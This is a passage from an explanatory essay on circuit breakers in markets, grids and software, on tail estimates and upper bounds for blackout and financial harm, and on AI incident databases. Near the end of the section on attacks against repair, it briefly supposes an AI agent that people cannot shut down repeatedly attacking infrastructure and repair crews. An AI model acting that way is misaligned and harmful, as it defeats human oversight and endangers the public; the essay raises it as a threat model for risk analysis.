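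This is probably why the halts clustered in funds, which makes the episode a small cascade of safeguards. In its preliminary report, the SEC attributed some of the volatility to trading rules and opening procedures. A later paper by SEC staff also examined the lack of a uniform approach among exchanges, according to the law firm Katten. The market-wide breaker would have halted the funds and the shares they held together, but the index did not fall the 7% needed to trigger it.

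### China's four days

China introduced market-wide halts on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in an index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index hit both thresholds on the first day and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator dropped the rule that evening. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, by Wang, Kim and colleagues, covers the effects on prices and traders, including spillovers between two classes of Chinese shares, and its verdict is unfavourable.

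The Chinese rule had the same weakness as the American one of 1997. In both, the second trigger was less than three percentage points below the first, and reaching it closed the market for the day. After the first halt, another small fall would prevent anyone from selling until the next trading day, so investors had a good reason to sell immediately. The American working group thought this might have added to the selling in 1997.

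### March 2020

The wider American triggers were first used when the Covid-19 pandemic reached the United States. The index fell 7% on four days within a ten-day period.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after opening | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

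The 13% trigger never tripped, but the index fell further after every halt. A trading halt limits the speed of a fall but not its eventual size, so 1 + ln c overstates what it can do.

The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading on time, every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of each halt's end, and quoted prices became steadier afterwards. However, the exchanges were judging their own rules, and some of the calm would have come anyway, because prices usually swing most at the opening and three of the halts came in the first six minutes.

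*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a comparison group to estimate what would have happened without the halts. Prices swung more just after trading resumed, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume rose, and people bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest, so the study concludes that halts help stabilise the market. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, also found that selling pressure eased after the halts. Together, these findings are fair evidence that the halts helped a little and stronger evidence that they did not repeat what had happened in China.

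### The magnet effect

The prospect of a trading halt can cause the price fall that triggers one. Some investors sell early because they fear a halt will lock them into their positions. Their sales push the price toward the trigger, which gives others more reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed in theory that traders who expect a halt bring their trades forward, which can make prices swing more. If there is a main market and a smaller one, some traders also move to the smaller one, and the volatility moves with them.

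Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, modelled a market in which investors trade to share risk. In the model, a circuit breaker lowered the share price and made it more volatile, which made the price more likely to reach the level that triggers a halt. This could happen because, for example, investors who bought shares with borrowed money can usually sell some when prices fall, but not during a halt. Cautious borrowers therefore all sell at the same time, before the halt begins.

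In the published version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) predict that volatility rises drastically as the market nears the trigger, trading surges, and large falls become more likely relative to large rises. They found support for these predictions in market data. According to the longer abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), the effect on welfare depends on why people trade. A halt does little damage if it interrupts irrational speculation, but it can do a lot if it stops people from reducing a risk they can't bear.

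The Working Group found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It cited 11 March 2020, when the index fell 6.07% but did not reach 7%, and other days when the index fell past 7% without settling there. The first point rests on a single day, and the second is weak because the magnet effect concerns trading before a halt, not after it. Since the price bands began, the index had fallen at least 6% on five days, and on four of them it reached 7%. If large daily falls follow a power law with α = 3, a common estimate for shares, 63% of falls of at least 6% reach 7%. The index would then reach 7% on at least four of five such days 39% of the time, even without a magnet effect.

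Three of the four halts also came so soon after the opening that there was little time for a rush. The most direct evidence against the magnet effect is the World Federation of Exchanges' finding that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, which is hard to reconcile with the surge of trading in the model. So the effect makes sense in theory and may well have operated in China, but with triggers as wide as America's it is too weak to detect in four halts.

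### Load shedding and islands

Power grids have a breaker, called load shedding, that comes much closer to a true cap. When a power station fails and the grid frequency drops too far, automatic relays cut off blocks of customers in steps until supply matches demand again. Engineers choose the blocks in advance, so they accept a loss of known size, perhaps a tenth of the customers, to keep power on for everyone else.

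Load shedding works only against a shortage of power. Spain's problem in April 2025 was high voltage, which disconnecting customers tends to make worse. In Virginia in 2026, the grid had already lost too much demand, and shedding more would have increased the surplus.

Islanding splits a grid into areas that can run alone. An island that uses 10,000 MW but generates only 8,000 must shed 2,000 MW at once or lose power entirely, so it matters where the boundaries lie. In the August 2003 blackout, the boundaries fell wherever lines happened to disconnect, and only some islands kept power. When Spain and Portugal separated from the rest of the European grid in 2025, both lost power, but almost everyone on the other side stayed connected.

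If separation contains failures, why connect grids at all? *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) simulates two networks as sandpiles. A node that holds more grains than its limit topples, passing one grain to each neighbour, which may then topple too. Each node has a probability p of a link to the other network.

Raising p from 0.0005 to 0.075 cut the chance of a cascade through more than half of one network by 70%, because the neighbouring network took some of the excess load. Raising p further increased the chance again. The extra links between the networks let more load flow back from the neighbour. Each link also added capacity, so more load could build up before a node toppled.

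Extra links between the two networks protected each one but allowed larger cascades across the whole system. Isolating the networks did the most to prevent small cascades but made the largest cascades within each network worse. When the two networks differed, only one of them could have the number of links that suited it.

Brummitt and colleagues also ran the model on the layout of two real grids in the south-eastern United States, which have 439 and 504 nodes and just eight links between them. Electricity does not move like the sand in the model, so the 70% is not a forecast for any actual grid. But both effects found in the model appeared in the Virginia event, when neighbouring grids absorbed much of the surplus and the disturbance reached as far as Chicago.

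### Isolation in software

Staged rollouts limit software failures in a similar way. A company installs a new version on a few servers, waits, and then extends it to more. If 1% of the servers get it first and a defect appears during the wait, at most 1% fail. CrowdStrike's faulty update of 2024 had the kind of defect this method catches, because it crashed computers immediately.

A company can also divide a service into isolated cells. If there are 20 cells, each with its own servers and 5% of the users, a failure that stays in one cell affects only that 5%. The circuit-breaker pattern protects one program from another. If program A calls program B and gets, say, five failures in a row, A stops calling for 30 seconds. It then sends a single trial request and resumes normal calls only if that succeeds. The pause gives B time to recover, whereas constant retries would keep it overloaded.

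The Microsoft outage of November 2026 is a hard case for these methods. The July defect had been running worldwide for more than three months, longer than any company would wait between rollout stages. Spiker reports in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (2026) that even "feature flags", switches that turn off new code, could not quickly undo a change that old. The automatic recovery system did not help either, because it was not designed for a failure this broad.

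Microsoft's regional partitions did not contain the failure. Every region had the same defect, so partitioning could work only if it also kept out extra traffic from other regions. Exchange traffic in India collapsed after 11 p.m. local time, when local users were unlikely to overload the servers. This suggests that load arrived from elsewhere, although retries may have contributed. Automatically redistributing traffic is a good safeguard when a few servers fail for unrelated reasons, but it spreads the failure when all the servers share a weakness.

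Servers can also shed load by refusing requests above a safe limit. Some users would then get an error while the rest kept their email. But the company has to know the limit. Microsoft believed its servers could handle far more load than the defect allowed, so any limit based on the load tests would have been too high.

Breakers can also fail. ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained* describes an earlier outage of Azure Front Door, Microsoft's content delivery network, that began with a mistaken settings change. Protective checks should have blocked the change, but a software bug had disabled them. If the breaker in the first example, set at 100, fails one time in 50, the expected loss rises only from 5.6 to 5.8. But losses above 100, which a perfect breaker would prevent, still happen at a fiftieth of their frequency without a breaker, and more often if the accident that should trigger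 the breaker can also disable it.

### When the traders are AI agents

Regulators designed trading halts for people, who need minutes to make sense of a falling market. The exchanges' halting system receives a new S&P 500 value once a second, so an agent that acts every millisecond could act 1,000 times between updates. In March 2020, Chicago's futures exchange still halted trading manually, about a minute after each halt in shares, and around 4,400 contracts were traded in those gaps.

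Agents may also learn to anticipate a halt. The trading programs in Goldstein's experiments learned, without instruction, to tie their behaviour to price thresholds, and a published 7% trigger is one such threshold. If enough agents learned to sell after a 6% fall, the market would collapse at that point. They might equally learn to buy, because after the halts of March 2020 more shares hit the top of their price bands than the bottom, and a program trained on that month could predict a rebound. Nobody seems to have tested whether agents would learn to sell or to buy.

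An exchange could make its trigger harder to exploit by keeping it secret or varying it at random. But buyers need to know the rules. In 2010, doubt about which trades the exchanges would cancel was a reason not to buy.

A halt may also help AI agents less than it helps human traders. A fund manager can spend 15 minutes phoning clients and reading the news. A program that has already processed the news gains nothing by waiting, and thousands of copies of one model may resubmit the same orders when trading resumes. In that case, the halt helps only if owners use it to check their agents or if other buyers arrive. In Aldridge's simulated market, market makers who had left returned only after much less money was following the herd, and a halt alone does not reduce that amount.

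Restarting everything at once is dangerous for some systems and necessary for others. Microsoft's engineers had to restart servers in large groups so that the waiting traffic would not overwhelm them one by one. But many agents retrying at the same instant can overload a service, and random delays would spread out their demand. The prices of shares and of the funds that own them depend on one another, so reopening them piecemeal on 24 August 2015 caused harm. Exchanges manage reopening with an auction, which collects orders and then trades them at a single price, so an agent gains little by being a millisecond early.

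Who owns the switch also matters. A kill switch that stops one firm's faulty agent removes the source of the trouble and leaves the rest of the market open. But in 2010 many trading firms had their own switches, and buyers disappeared when these all tripped at once.

### Proposals in 2026

Financial regulators have begun to consider circuit breakers for AI, but the main ideas of 2026 are still open questions. In June, Breeden of the Bank of England raised a market-wide kill switch as one of several ideas that further work could explore, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Another was whether agents' objectives could include public policy aims.

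FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reports her view that regulators should ask whether the financial system can observe and contain what agents do, as well as whether each firm uses its models properly. Observation has to come first, because a circuit breaker that trips when AI models are at fault must distinguish a faulty model from a correct one reacting to bad news. No exchange can measure that difference. Exchanges can trigger a breaker on price without knowing what caused the move, but that breaker can't target AI specifically.

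Seers (2026) reports that the Bank is also considering "enhanced recovery", under which one bank could take over another's basic functions during a disruption. This would loosen the coupling between a bank and its customers, who would have an alternative, as Microsoft Teams did in November. It would also put extra load on the second bank, and if both banks ran the same software, the arrangement could spread the failure from the first to the second.

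The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission held a forum on 28 October about whether and how its rules apply to trades by autonomous agents. The agenda listed topics but no proposals, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026).

### When a breaker shortens the tail

Speed is the most demanding condition, because an unchanged breaker can become much weaker as the system around it speeds up. Suppose failures double at every step, each step takes a minute, and the breaker acts after ten minutes. By then, one failure has become about 1,000. If AI halves the length of each step and the breaker still takes ten minutes, one failure becomes about a million. With α = 1, raising the cap from 1,000 to a million raises the expected loss from 7.9 to 14.8.

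A pause also has to remove whatever is driving the cascade. It helps when buyers have left the market but can return, or when a server needs time to clear its queue. It helps much less when prices are falling for good reason, or when every server will restart with the same defect.

A circuit breaker has to cover the parts that depend on one another, or the loss moves to whichever part is still running. Its trigger should lie well outside ordinary conditions, and a second, harsher trigger well beyond the first. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) calls trading breakers "ill-understood and understudied", so nobody should expect to get these thresholds right the first time.

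A circuit breaker that stops only small cascades can make large ones more frequent, unless people investigate each trip as they would an accident. In the OPA model of the power grid, better handling of minor overloads had this effect.

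## Upper bounds on the harm from infrastructure and financial accidents

If no circuit breaker stops an accident, it ends when nothing is left to fail. When the tail is heavy, the average harm depends strongly on this upper limit on harm, and people use at least three different numbers for it.

The largest blackout so far on the western North American grid, the recorded maximum, is 30,390 MW. The physical maximum is about 150,000 MW, which would be the loss of everything the grid supplies. A modelled maximum is the largest event a model allows, and a plain power law has no upper limit. With the exponent of 0.98 from the western record, about one in five blackouts at least as large as the recorded maximum would reach 150,000 MW, and some would exceed it, which is impossible.

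Carreras and colleagues point out that the historical record is not enough to determine how likely the very largest blackouts are, because no North American interconnection (a grid whose generators all run in step) has ever blacked out entirely or almost entirely. Such blackouts may be rare or nearly impossible, and models of cascading failures are consistent with either, depending on how easily failures spread.

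The recorded maximum is the easiest upper bound to find but the least reliable, because one new event can far exceed it. In July 2026, an event in Virginia raised the record for lost data-centre demand to two and a half times its previous level.

### Deaths in blackouts

India's blackout of 31 July 2012 affected more people than any other. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports 620 million people in 20 of India's 28 states, while Scientific American's *Why India Just Suffered the World's Biggest Blackout* reports 700 million. The lower figure counts everyone living in the area, including about 300 million people who already had no electricity. According to World Nuclear News' *Blackout a wake-up call for India*, the system was back to normal after 32.5 hours. Indians were used to blackouts, and many hospitals, airports and large businesses had their own generators, so the disruption was milder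 than the number of people suggests.

Death tolls come from two methods that give very different answers. Officials count the deaths they can attribute to the event. In Texas, they used disaster forms, reports from the people who certify deaths, and a review of death certificates (The Texas Tribune, *At least 111 people died in Texas during winter storm*, 2021). Statisticians instead estimate how many people would have died without the event and subtract that from the actual number of deaths. Their figure can include people no official would list as victims of the blackout, such as a heart patient whose ambulance came late.

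| Place and year | Population | Official deaths | Estimated excess deaths | Excess per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2003 | 8 million | At least 11 (whole blackout) | 90 | 11 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | 3.3 million | 64 | 2,975 | 900 |
| Texas, 2021 | 29 million | 246 | 702 (426 to 978) | 24 |
| Mainland Spain, 2025 | 45 million | 7 | 167 (28 to 300) | 4 |

The excess-death figures for New York come from Anderson and Bell (2012), those for Texas from BuzzFeed News, and those for Spain from Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*. Researchers at George Washington University produced the Puerto Rican estimate, which the authorities now accept, according to *The Grave Yard Doesn’t Lie* (2021). The figure of 11 deaths from the 2003 blackout comes from The Washington Times (2017).

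Puerto Rico had the fewest people but by far the most deaths. Large parts of the island had no power for months after Hurricane Maria, whereas Spain had its power back within a day, in mild weather. The hurricane also killed people directly, so the blackout did not cause all 2,975 deaths.

The Texas death toll presents the same difficulty. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that 161 of the 246 official deaths were from cold and 19 from carbon monoxide. But neighbouring states that had the same storm without mass blackouts saw no similar jump in deaths, which is fairly good evidence that losing power made the cold much deadlier.

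The Spanish estimate covers the day of the blackout and the next two days. Over the whole week, Konstantinoudis and Riou put the excess at only 72 deaths, with a range from 202 fewer than expected to 319 more. Some very frail people may have died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. The researchers found no clear excess in Portugal.

### Other industries and the 2008 crisis

Measuring harm in money changes the ranking again. The San Antonio Current puts the damage from the Texas storm at $195 billion, about 20 times the highest common estimate for the 2003 blackout, which left far more people without power.

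Financial crises can cost far more than infrastructure accidents. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated in 2013 that the 2008 crisis had cost the United States $6 trillion to $14 trillion in output, or 40% to 90% of what the country produces in a year. Such estimates compare actual output with the level it would have reached if earlier growth had continued. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England had earlier put the worldwide loss at $60 trillion to $200 trillion, depending on how much of the fall in output proved permanent. Both estimates are too high if some of the earlier growth was part of the bubble.

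The deadliest industrial accidents released something dangerous. When the Banqiao dam and others in China collapsed in 1975, the floods killed about 26,000 people by official figures, and estimates that include the famine and disease afterwards exceed 150,000. The chemical leak at Bhopal killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. The Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986 killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months, and United Nations agencies later projected up to 4,000 deaths from cancer among the people most exposed. Fukushima released less radiation than Chernobyl but was by far the most expensive nuclear accident.

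A failed grid or payment system does harm mostly by cutting off a service. People usually have hours or days before the lack of it kills them. The villagers below the Banqiao dam did not have that much time when it collapsed.

### Insurers' scenarios

Insurers need to know how much they might have to pay after an event worse than any on record. *Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the London insurance market Lloyd's and researchers at Cambridge, describes a hypothetical attack in the north-eastern United States. Hackers plant malicious software in power-station control rooms, wait for months, then destroy 50 generators in one day. Fifteen states and Washington DC lose power, affecting 93 million people.

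About half of the area has power again within three days, but parts of New York City wait up to two weeks. Much of the delay comes from caution, because companies don't want to reconnect their generators until they know what destroyed the others. The scenario has three versions:

| Generators destroyed | Time to restore 90% of the area | Lost US output over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 weeks | $243 billion |
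| 50 | 3 weeks | $544 billion |
| 100 | 4 weeks | $1,024 billion |

The loss more than doubles between the first two versions solely because repairs take longer. The researchers assumed that the hackers would attack only once and would not interfere with repairs. They also assumed that the affected region's exports would stop completely and that consumption and labour productivity would fall by half during the outage. They put the chance of such an event within the one-in-200 standard that insurers must be able to survive.

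Lloyd's (2023) modelled a cyberattack on a major payments system, with worldwide losses of $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion over five years. It gives the mildest version a 3.32% chance of happening in five years and the most severe a 0.12% chance, but also calls them one-in-30-year and one-in-1,000-year events. Those frequencies fit the percentages if they are yearly chances, so the true estimates could be about five times higher or lower than a reader assumes.

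These versions, treated as points on a frequency–severity curve, imply an α of about 1.8, a lighter tail than in the North American blackout record. If α were 1, the worst version would be four to five times as likely. The solar storm scenario in Lloyd's (2025) has losses of $1.2 trillion to $9.1 trillion, or 0.2% to 1.4% of world output.

The worst versions are only the most severe cases the researchers modelled. By the Dallas estimate, the 2008 crisis cost the United States alone about as much as the worst solar storm in the scenario would cost the whole world. An insurer can reasonably use such scenarios to test its reserves, but they don't show that nothing worse can happen.

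### Estimating a tail with a known end

If the record suggests an infinite average and common sense says there must be a limit, an analyst can build the limit into the estimate. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, describe a way to do this when the maximum, H, is known from other evidence. It takes three steps:

1. Stretch the scale so that the maximum moves to infinity. If L is the smallest event that counts, an event of size y becomes z = L − H ln((H − y)/(H − L)).
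2. Fit a power-law tail to the stretched sizes, as though they had no limit.
3. Convert the fitted curve back to the original scale and calculate the average.

With L = 1 and H = 1,000, an event of size 10 becomes 10.05, one of size 500 becomes 693, and one of size 990 becomes about 4,600. The ordinary events that make up the record therefore keep almost the same sizes, and the stretching matters only near the maximum, where there are usually no data.

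Taleb and Cirillo call the result the shadow mean, because it isn't visible in the data. For α = 0.8 and a smallest event of 1, the shadow mean is 14.3 when H is 1,000 and 69 when H is a million. The earlier calculation, which capped accidents at the maximum, gave 15.9 and 75. The shadow means are slightly lower because Taleb and Cirillo's method makes events gradually rarer as they approach the maximum, instead of counting every larger event as equal to it.

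*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) applies the method to deaths in wars, with the world's population as the maximum. For wars above 145,000 deaths, the shadow standard deviation, a measure of how much the death tolls vary, is about 308 million, three times the figure calculated directly from the record. The direct figure understates the variation because the record does not contain the worst possible war.

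The method can't find H. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), which uses it for pandemics, acknowledges that no model can distinguish a very high limit from no limit using the data. For the power lost in a blackout, H is the size of the grid. H is much harder to set for deaths. The population served by the grid is a valid limit but far too high, since no blackout has killed more than a tiny share of the people it reached. Setting a lower limit requires an argument about how people die when services fail and what prevents those deaths.

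### Dragon kings

Extending a power law can also make the largest accidents look too rare. In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, Sornette (2009) calls events "dragon kings" if they are larger than the power law for smaller events predicts because an additional mechanism produced them. When a material cracks under strain, the energies of the small cracks follow a power law, but the final break releases many times more energy than any of them. Such events appear as a bump on a frequency–severity curve.

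Sornette's financial example shows how an analyst can miss an outlier. The Nasdaq share index fell 10% in a day about once in four years, or one trading day in 1,000. If the days were independent, three such falls in a row would happen about once in four million years. Yet several crashes of that size or larger have happened within decades, because in a crash one day's fall helps cause the next. Each day's fall fits the ordinary distribution, so an analyst sees the outlier only by treating the run as one event.

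The most relevant evidence comes from nuclear power. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) collected 174 accidents since 1946 and estimated the cost of each in dollars, counting each death as $6 million. Serious accidents became less frequent per reactor over the decades. Among those costing at least $20 million, the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the tail became much heavier, with an α of about 0.55. The paper suggests that better safety after Three Mile Island may have suppressed small accidents but led to larger ones.

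The five-premise argument predicts much the same change for AI, so this is one of the best precedents for it. But the comparison is based on 44 accidents before 1980 and 59 after. Companies also seem to have reported more of their small accidents after Three Mile Island, which would lower the median even if nothing else had changed.

It is less clear that the largest accidents were dragon kings. Fukushima accounts for almost 60% of the total cost, but this is not very surprising, because with an α of 0.55 the largest event typically accounts for about 45%. The amounts of radiation released are better evidence, since accidents above a certain size seem to escalate out of control, but only 33 accidents have a radiation score.

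*Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) concludes that the largest nuclear accidents were dragon kings, although the shape of the data weakened its tests. The evidence elsewhere is mixed. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) calls it inconclusive in several cases, including earthquakes. Sornette and Ouillon, who advocate the idea, describe the field as "very delicate and difficult" in *Dragon-kings* (2012).

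If dragon kings exist in AI-dependent systems, a modelled maximum based on small accidents could be far too low, though the physical maximum would be unaffected.

### The case for a ceiling below extinction

The argument that infrastructure and financial accidents stop far short of human extinction has four premises: exposure is finite, systems are regional, people adapt, and repair begins at once.

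An accident can harm only the people and property exposed to it, but this limit alone does little to bound the harm, because large systems already reach hundreds of millions of people. The limit matters more in finance, because a crash can wipe out the value of shares and loans but leaves farms, factories and power stations standing, and people can keep using them once ownership is settled. The 2008 crisis was enormously expensive but destroyed none of these. A long failure of the payments system would be closer to a blackout, since people might be unable to pay for food that shops had in stock.

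Regional limits contain electricity failures well. India's blackout stayed within India, and the 2025 blackout hardly spread beyond Spain and Portugal. Software failures can spread worldwide, as those of Exchange Online and of computers running CrowdStrike's program did. A solar storm would also cross regional limits, and Lloyd's expects it to cost Europe nearly as much as North America. A shared cause could therefore disrupt several regions at once, leaving fewer neighbours able to send help.

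People can adapt to outages if they have prepared, but they prepare less when service is reliable. A hospital in a city with weekly blackouts tests its generator often, whereas one that has had power for 20 years may find out during the emergency that its generator doesn't start. In the Lloyd's blackout scenario, each failure takes away something people would have used to cope with the others. Electronic payments fail at once, cash machines are of little help, mobile phones stop after several hours as the masts' batteries run out, and drinking water runs short because the pumps stop.

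Repairs may take a long time even if they begin at once, because they depend on the services that have failed. Crews need fuel and telephones, and in the Lloyd's scenario the loss of communications makes it hard to know where to send them. Staff who have rarely run a system by hand would take even longer. In Puerto Rico, restoration took months even with outside help.

The problems these objections raise would make an accident longer and deadlier, but they don't remove the limit on its harm. Accidents slow down as fewer things are left to break, and repair crews can start with whatever matters most. A grid operator can prevent mass death by restoring just enough power for water, hospitals and food transport. For humanity to die out, even these services would have to fail everywhere for months or years, including in places that depend little on electricity, and no recorded failure has come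 close to that.

### A year without power

The strongest challenge comes from claims about a year-long power outage across the whole United States. Most of them concern an electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy from a high-altitude nuclear explosion that could damage electronics across a continent. Power Magazine reports that James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told a Senate committee of two estimates: that two-thirds of Americans would die within about a year, or that 90% would. Energy Skeptic quotes text from a House hearing that attributes the 90% figure to the EMP Commission, which Congress set up to study the threat.

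Other statements are much less definite. The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die* quotes a hearing witness who gave the Commission's estimate as "tens of millions, perhaps a great deal more". According to the Washington Examiner's *EMP Commission warns ‘blackout’ of electricity, food, water*, a later report by the Commission says only that millions would be likely to die. Nobody seems to have published a calculation that leads to 90%.

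The witness in *The National Interest* argued that farmers would miss the harvest, there would be no refrigeration or transport, and the country would have to live on what it had in the 1880s. About 50 million people lived in the United States in 1880, or 15% of today's population, which may be where some of the extreme figures come from. But Americans in the 1880s had horses, wells and the skills to use them, while Americans today have much better seeds and medical knowledge and could receive food from other countries. It isn't obvious which differences would matter more.

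Puerto Rico's excess deaths came to about 0.09% of its population in six months. At that rate, a year-long national blackout in the United States would kill about 600,000 people, roughly a five-hundredth of the number that the 90% claim implies. This estimate is probably too low, because Puerto Ricans got fuel, food and engineers from outside, and many had their power back well before the six months ended. A whole continent without power would run out of diesel for its trucks and water pumps, and the death rate would then rise sharply.

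The two figures differ so much mainly because the 90% claim assumes that nobody repairs anything important for a year. *The Washington Times* article argues that damage to less than 1% of a grid has been enough to black out all of it, which gives supporters some reason to take large failures seriously. But in 2003, the usual example, most of the equipment was intact and operators restarted it within days. A year-long national blackout would require something to destroy equipment that takes that long to replace, in nearly every region, and also prevent crews from running even small local grids for waterworks and food stores.

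If all that happened, tens of millions of deaths would be believable, and nobody has enough evidence to rule out more. The highest published claim about the worst national blackout is that 90% of Americans would die. That is about 300 million people, which would make the blackout by far the deadliest disaster in history, but it is less than 4% of humanity and far short of extinction.

### When something attacks the repair

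The upper bound depends most on repair, so it holds only if nobody keeps causing new damage. Suppose crews restore a fifth of the missing supply each day, which brings back about half in three days, as in the Lloyd's scenario. The average customer then loses five days of power. If an attacker also knocks out 5% of the working supply each day, the outage settles at 20% of supply. The average customer then loses about 76 days of power in the first year and keeps losing power until someone stops the attacker.

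Russia has repeatedly struck Ukraine's power grid since 2022, and crews have had to repair some sites several times. Ukraine has continued to function, so a sustained attack on infrastructure doesn't necessarily make a country collapse. But the total harm from such an attack depends on whether repairs keep pace with the damage, and the accident record contains no information about that.

Lloyd's argues that insurers should not think of a cyberattack on the grid as "unlimited in its potential scope". In its scenario, protective equipment stops the attack at 57% of the control rooms the hackers have broken into, and waiting longer increases the hackers' risk of discovery. These factors limit a small group that strikes once, but they would restrain an attacker much less if it could keep finding new ways in faster than defenders closed the old ones. An AI agent that people could not shut down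 might be such an attacker, and it might also attack the communications and supplies that repair crews rely on. The harm it could do would depend on its abilities and aims, which no frequency–severity curve of past blackouts or crashes can measure.

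## What incident records show about AI and accident sizes

Accident records could show whether AI is already changing how often ordinary accidents of each size happen. To answer this, a record would need to cover one kind of event, such as car crashes, and include a measure of each event's severity, such as the number of people hurt. It would also need to include exposure (the opportunities for harm, such as miles driven) and a comparison without AI. The comparison matters because a utility that starts using AI in its grid control room may have fewer blackouts the next year only because it trimmed the trees near its power lines.

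Driverless cars come close to having such a record, but finance, power grids and computing services do not, and the public databases of AI incidents can't supply one.

### The incident databases

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Volunteers submit the cases, mostly as news articles, and human editors decide which to include. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents there and 9,218 in a similar monitor from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The OECD monitor uses language models to pick incidents out of the news. It groups articles that appear within four days of one another, so a follow-up story a month later may count as a new incident.

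Before an incident reaches either database, somebody has to notice the harm, blame it on AI, write it down and tell someone else. The database then has to pick it up and accept it. An incident with a 90% chance of passing each of these six stages has a 53% chance of being included, but with a 50% chance at each stage, that falls to 1.6%. A death caused by a driverless car will probably pass every stage, while the harm from a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes may never be noticed.

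This bias distorts the shape of the curve as well as its height. Suppose the true curve is 1/N, but an accident ten times as large is twice as likely to get into the database. The recorded accidents then follow N^-0.7, the tilted curve from the earlier example. If editors later get better at finding small incidents, large ones will seem to become relatively rarer.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds severity scores to the same incidents. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) explains that the tool makes two requests to the language model Claude for each incident. The first asks for a summary of the reports and a list of the harms. The second asks for ratings of the harms in ten categories, such as physical harm and financial loss. The second request includes only the structured list, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings. Spot checks suggested that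 about 20% of incidents had a rating one or two points away from a person's. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, which publishes the tracker, the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other.

The scale runs from 0 to 5, where 1 means negligible harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the 1,498 incidents in the tracker in June 2026. For direct financial harm, 1,166 scored 1 and only 10 scored 5. These scores don't give a reliable frequency–severity curve because they only rank incidents. Nobody has established whether a 5 is ten or a hundred times as bad as a 4, and α depends on that ratio. So few incidents scored 5 that five ratings wrong by one point could also change that count by half.

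Many of the incidents were deliberate rather than accidental. Malicious actors account for 567 of them, mostly through fraud and manipulation, while failures and limitations of AI systems account for 314.

The published trends reveal little about the tail. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Severity* reports that toxic and malicious content has grown more severe over seven years, and that only one incident has caused more than negligible direct environmental damage. The repository's *Number of People Affected* reports a sharp 2024 rise in high-severity incidents that exposed more than a million people to risk. But those incidents didn't necessarily harm the people they exposed, and almost any flaw in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users exposes more than a million of them.

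Even the size of a single entry can be unclear. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) treats as unsettled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for deepfake investment scams in 2025, the 21 matching entries represented between 23 and 970,166 cases of harm. An analyst could plot these entries as 21 events, almost a million small ones, or a few very large ones.

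### Why a count is not a rate

The number of recorded incidents is the product of exposure (how much a system is used), harmful events per use and the share of those events that people report. All three are changing, so recorded incidents can rise while a system becomes safer. For example, they double if use triples, harmful events per use halve and the reported share rises by a third.

Companies that test driverless cars in California must report collisions to the state, so their reports can be used to check how misleading the incident counts are. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared those reports with the driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.12, so either series explains less than 2% of the variation in the other. They also used each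 series to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The phases matched in 15% of months, compared with 10% expected by chance. The result is discouraging because driverless-car crashes are among the AI incidents most likely to make the news.

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to separate exposure from harm per exposure:

1. Fix a question that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm counts and over what period.
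2. Estimate total harm and total exposure in two periods, from official data if possible and otherwise from indirect measures or experts. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, give no estimate.
3. Divide harm by exposure in each period.
4. Classify the trend:

| | Harm per exposure rises | Harm per exposure falls |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falls | Concentrating | Receding |

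US regulators recorded 537 driverless-car crashes with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Estimated mileage grew faster, from 57 million to 187 million miles, so the estimated rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. The mileage is partly extrapolated. With the uncertainties that Mengesha and colleagues assume, the 2025 rate was between 0.32 and 1.04 times the 2024 rate, so an improvement is likely but not certain.

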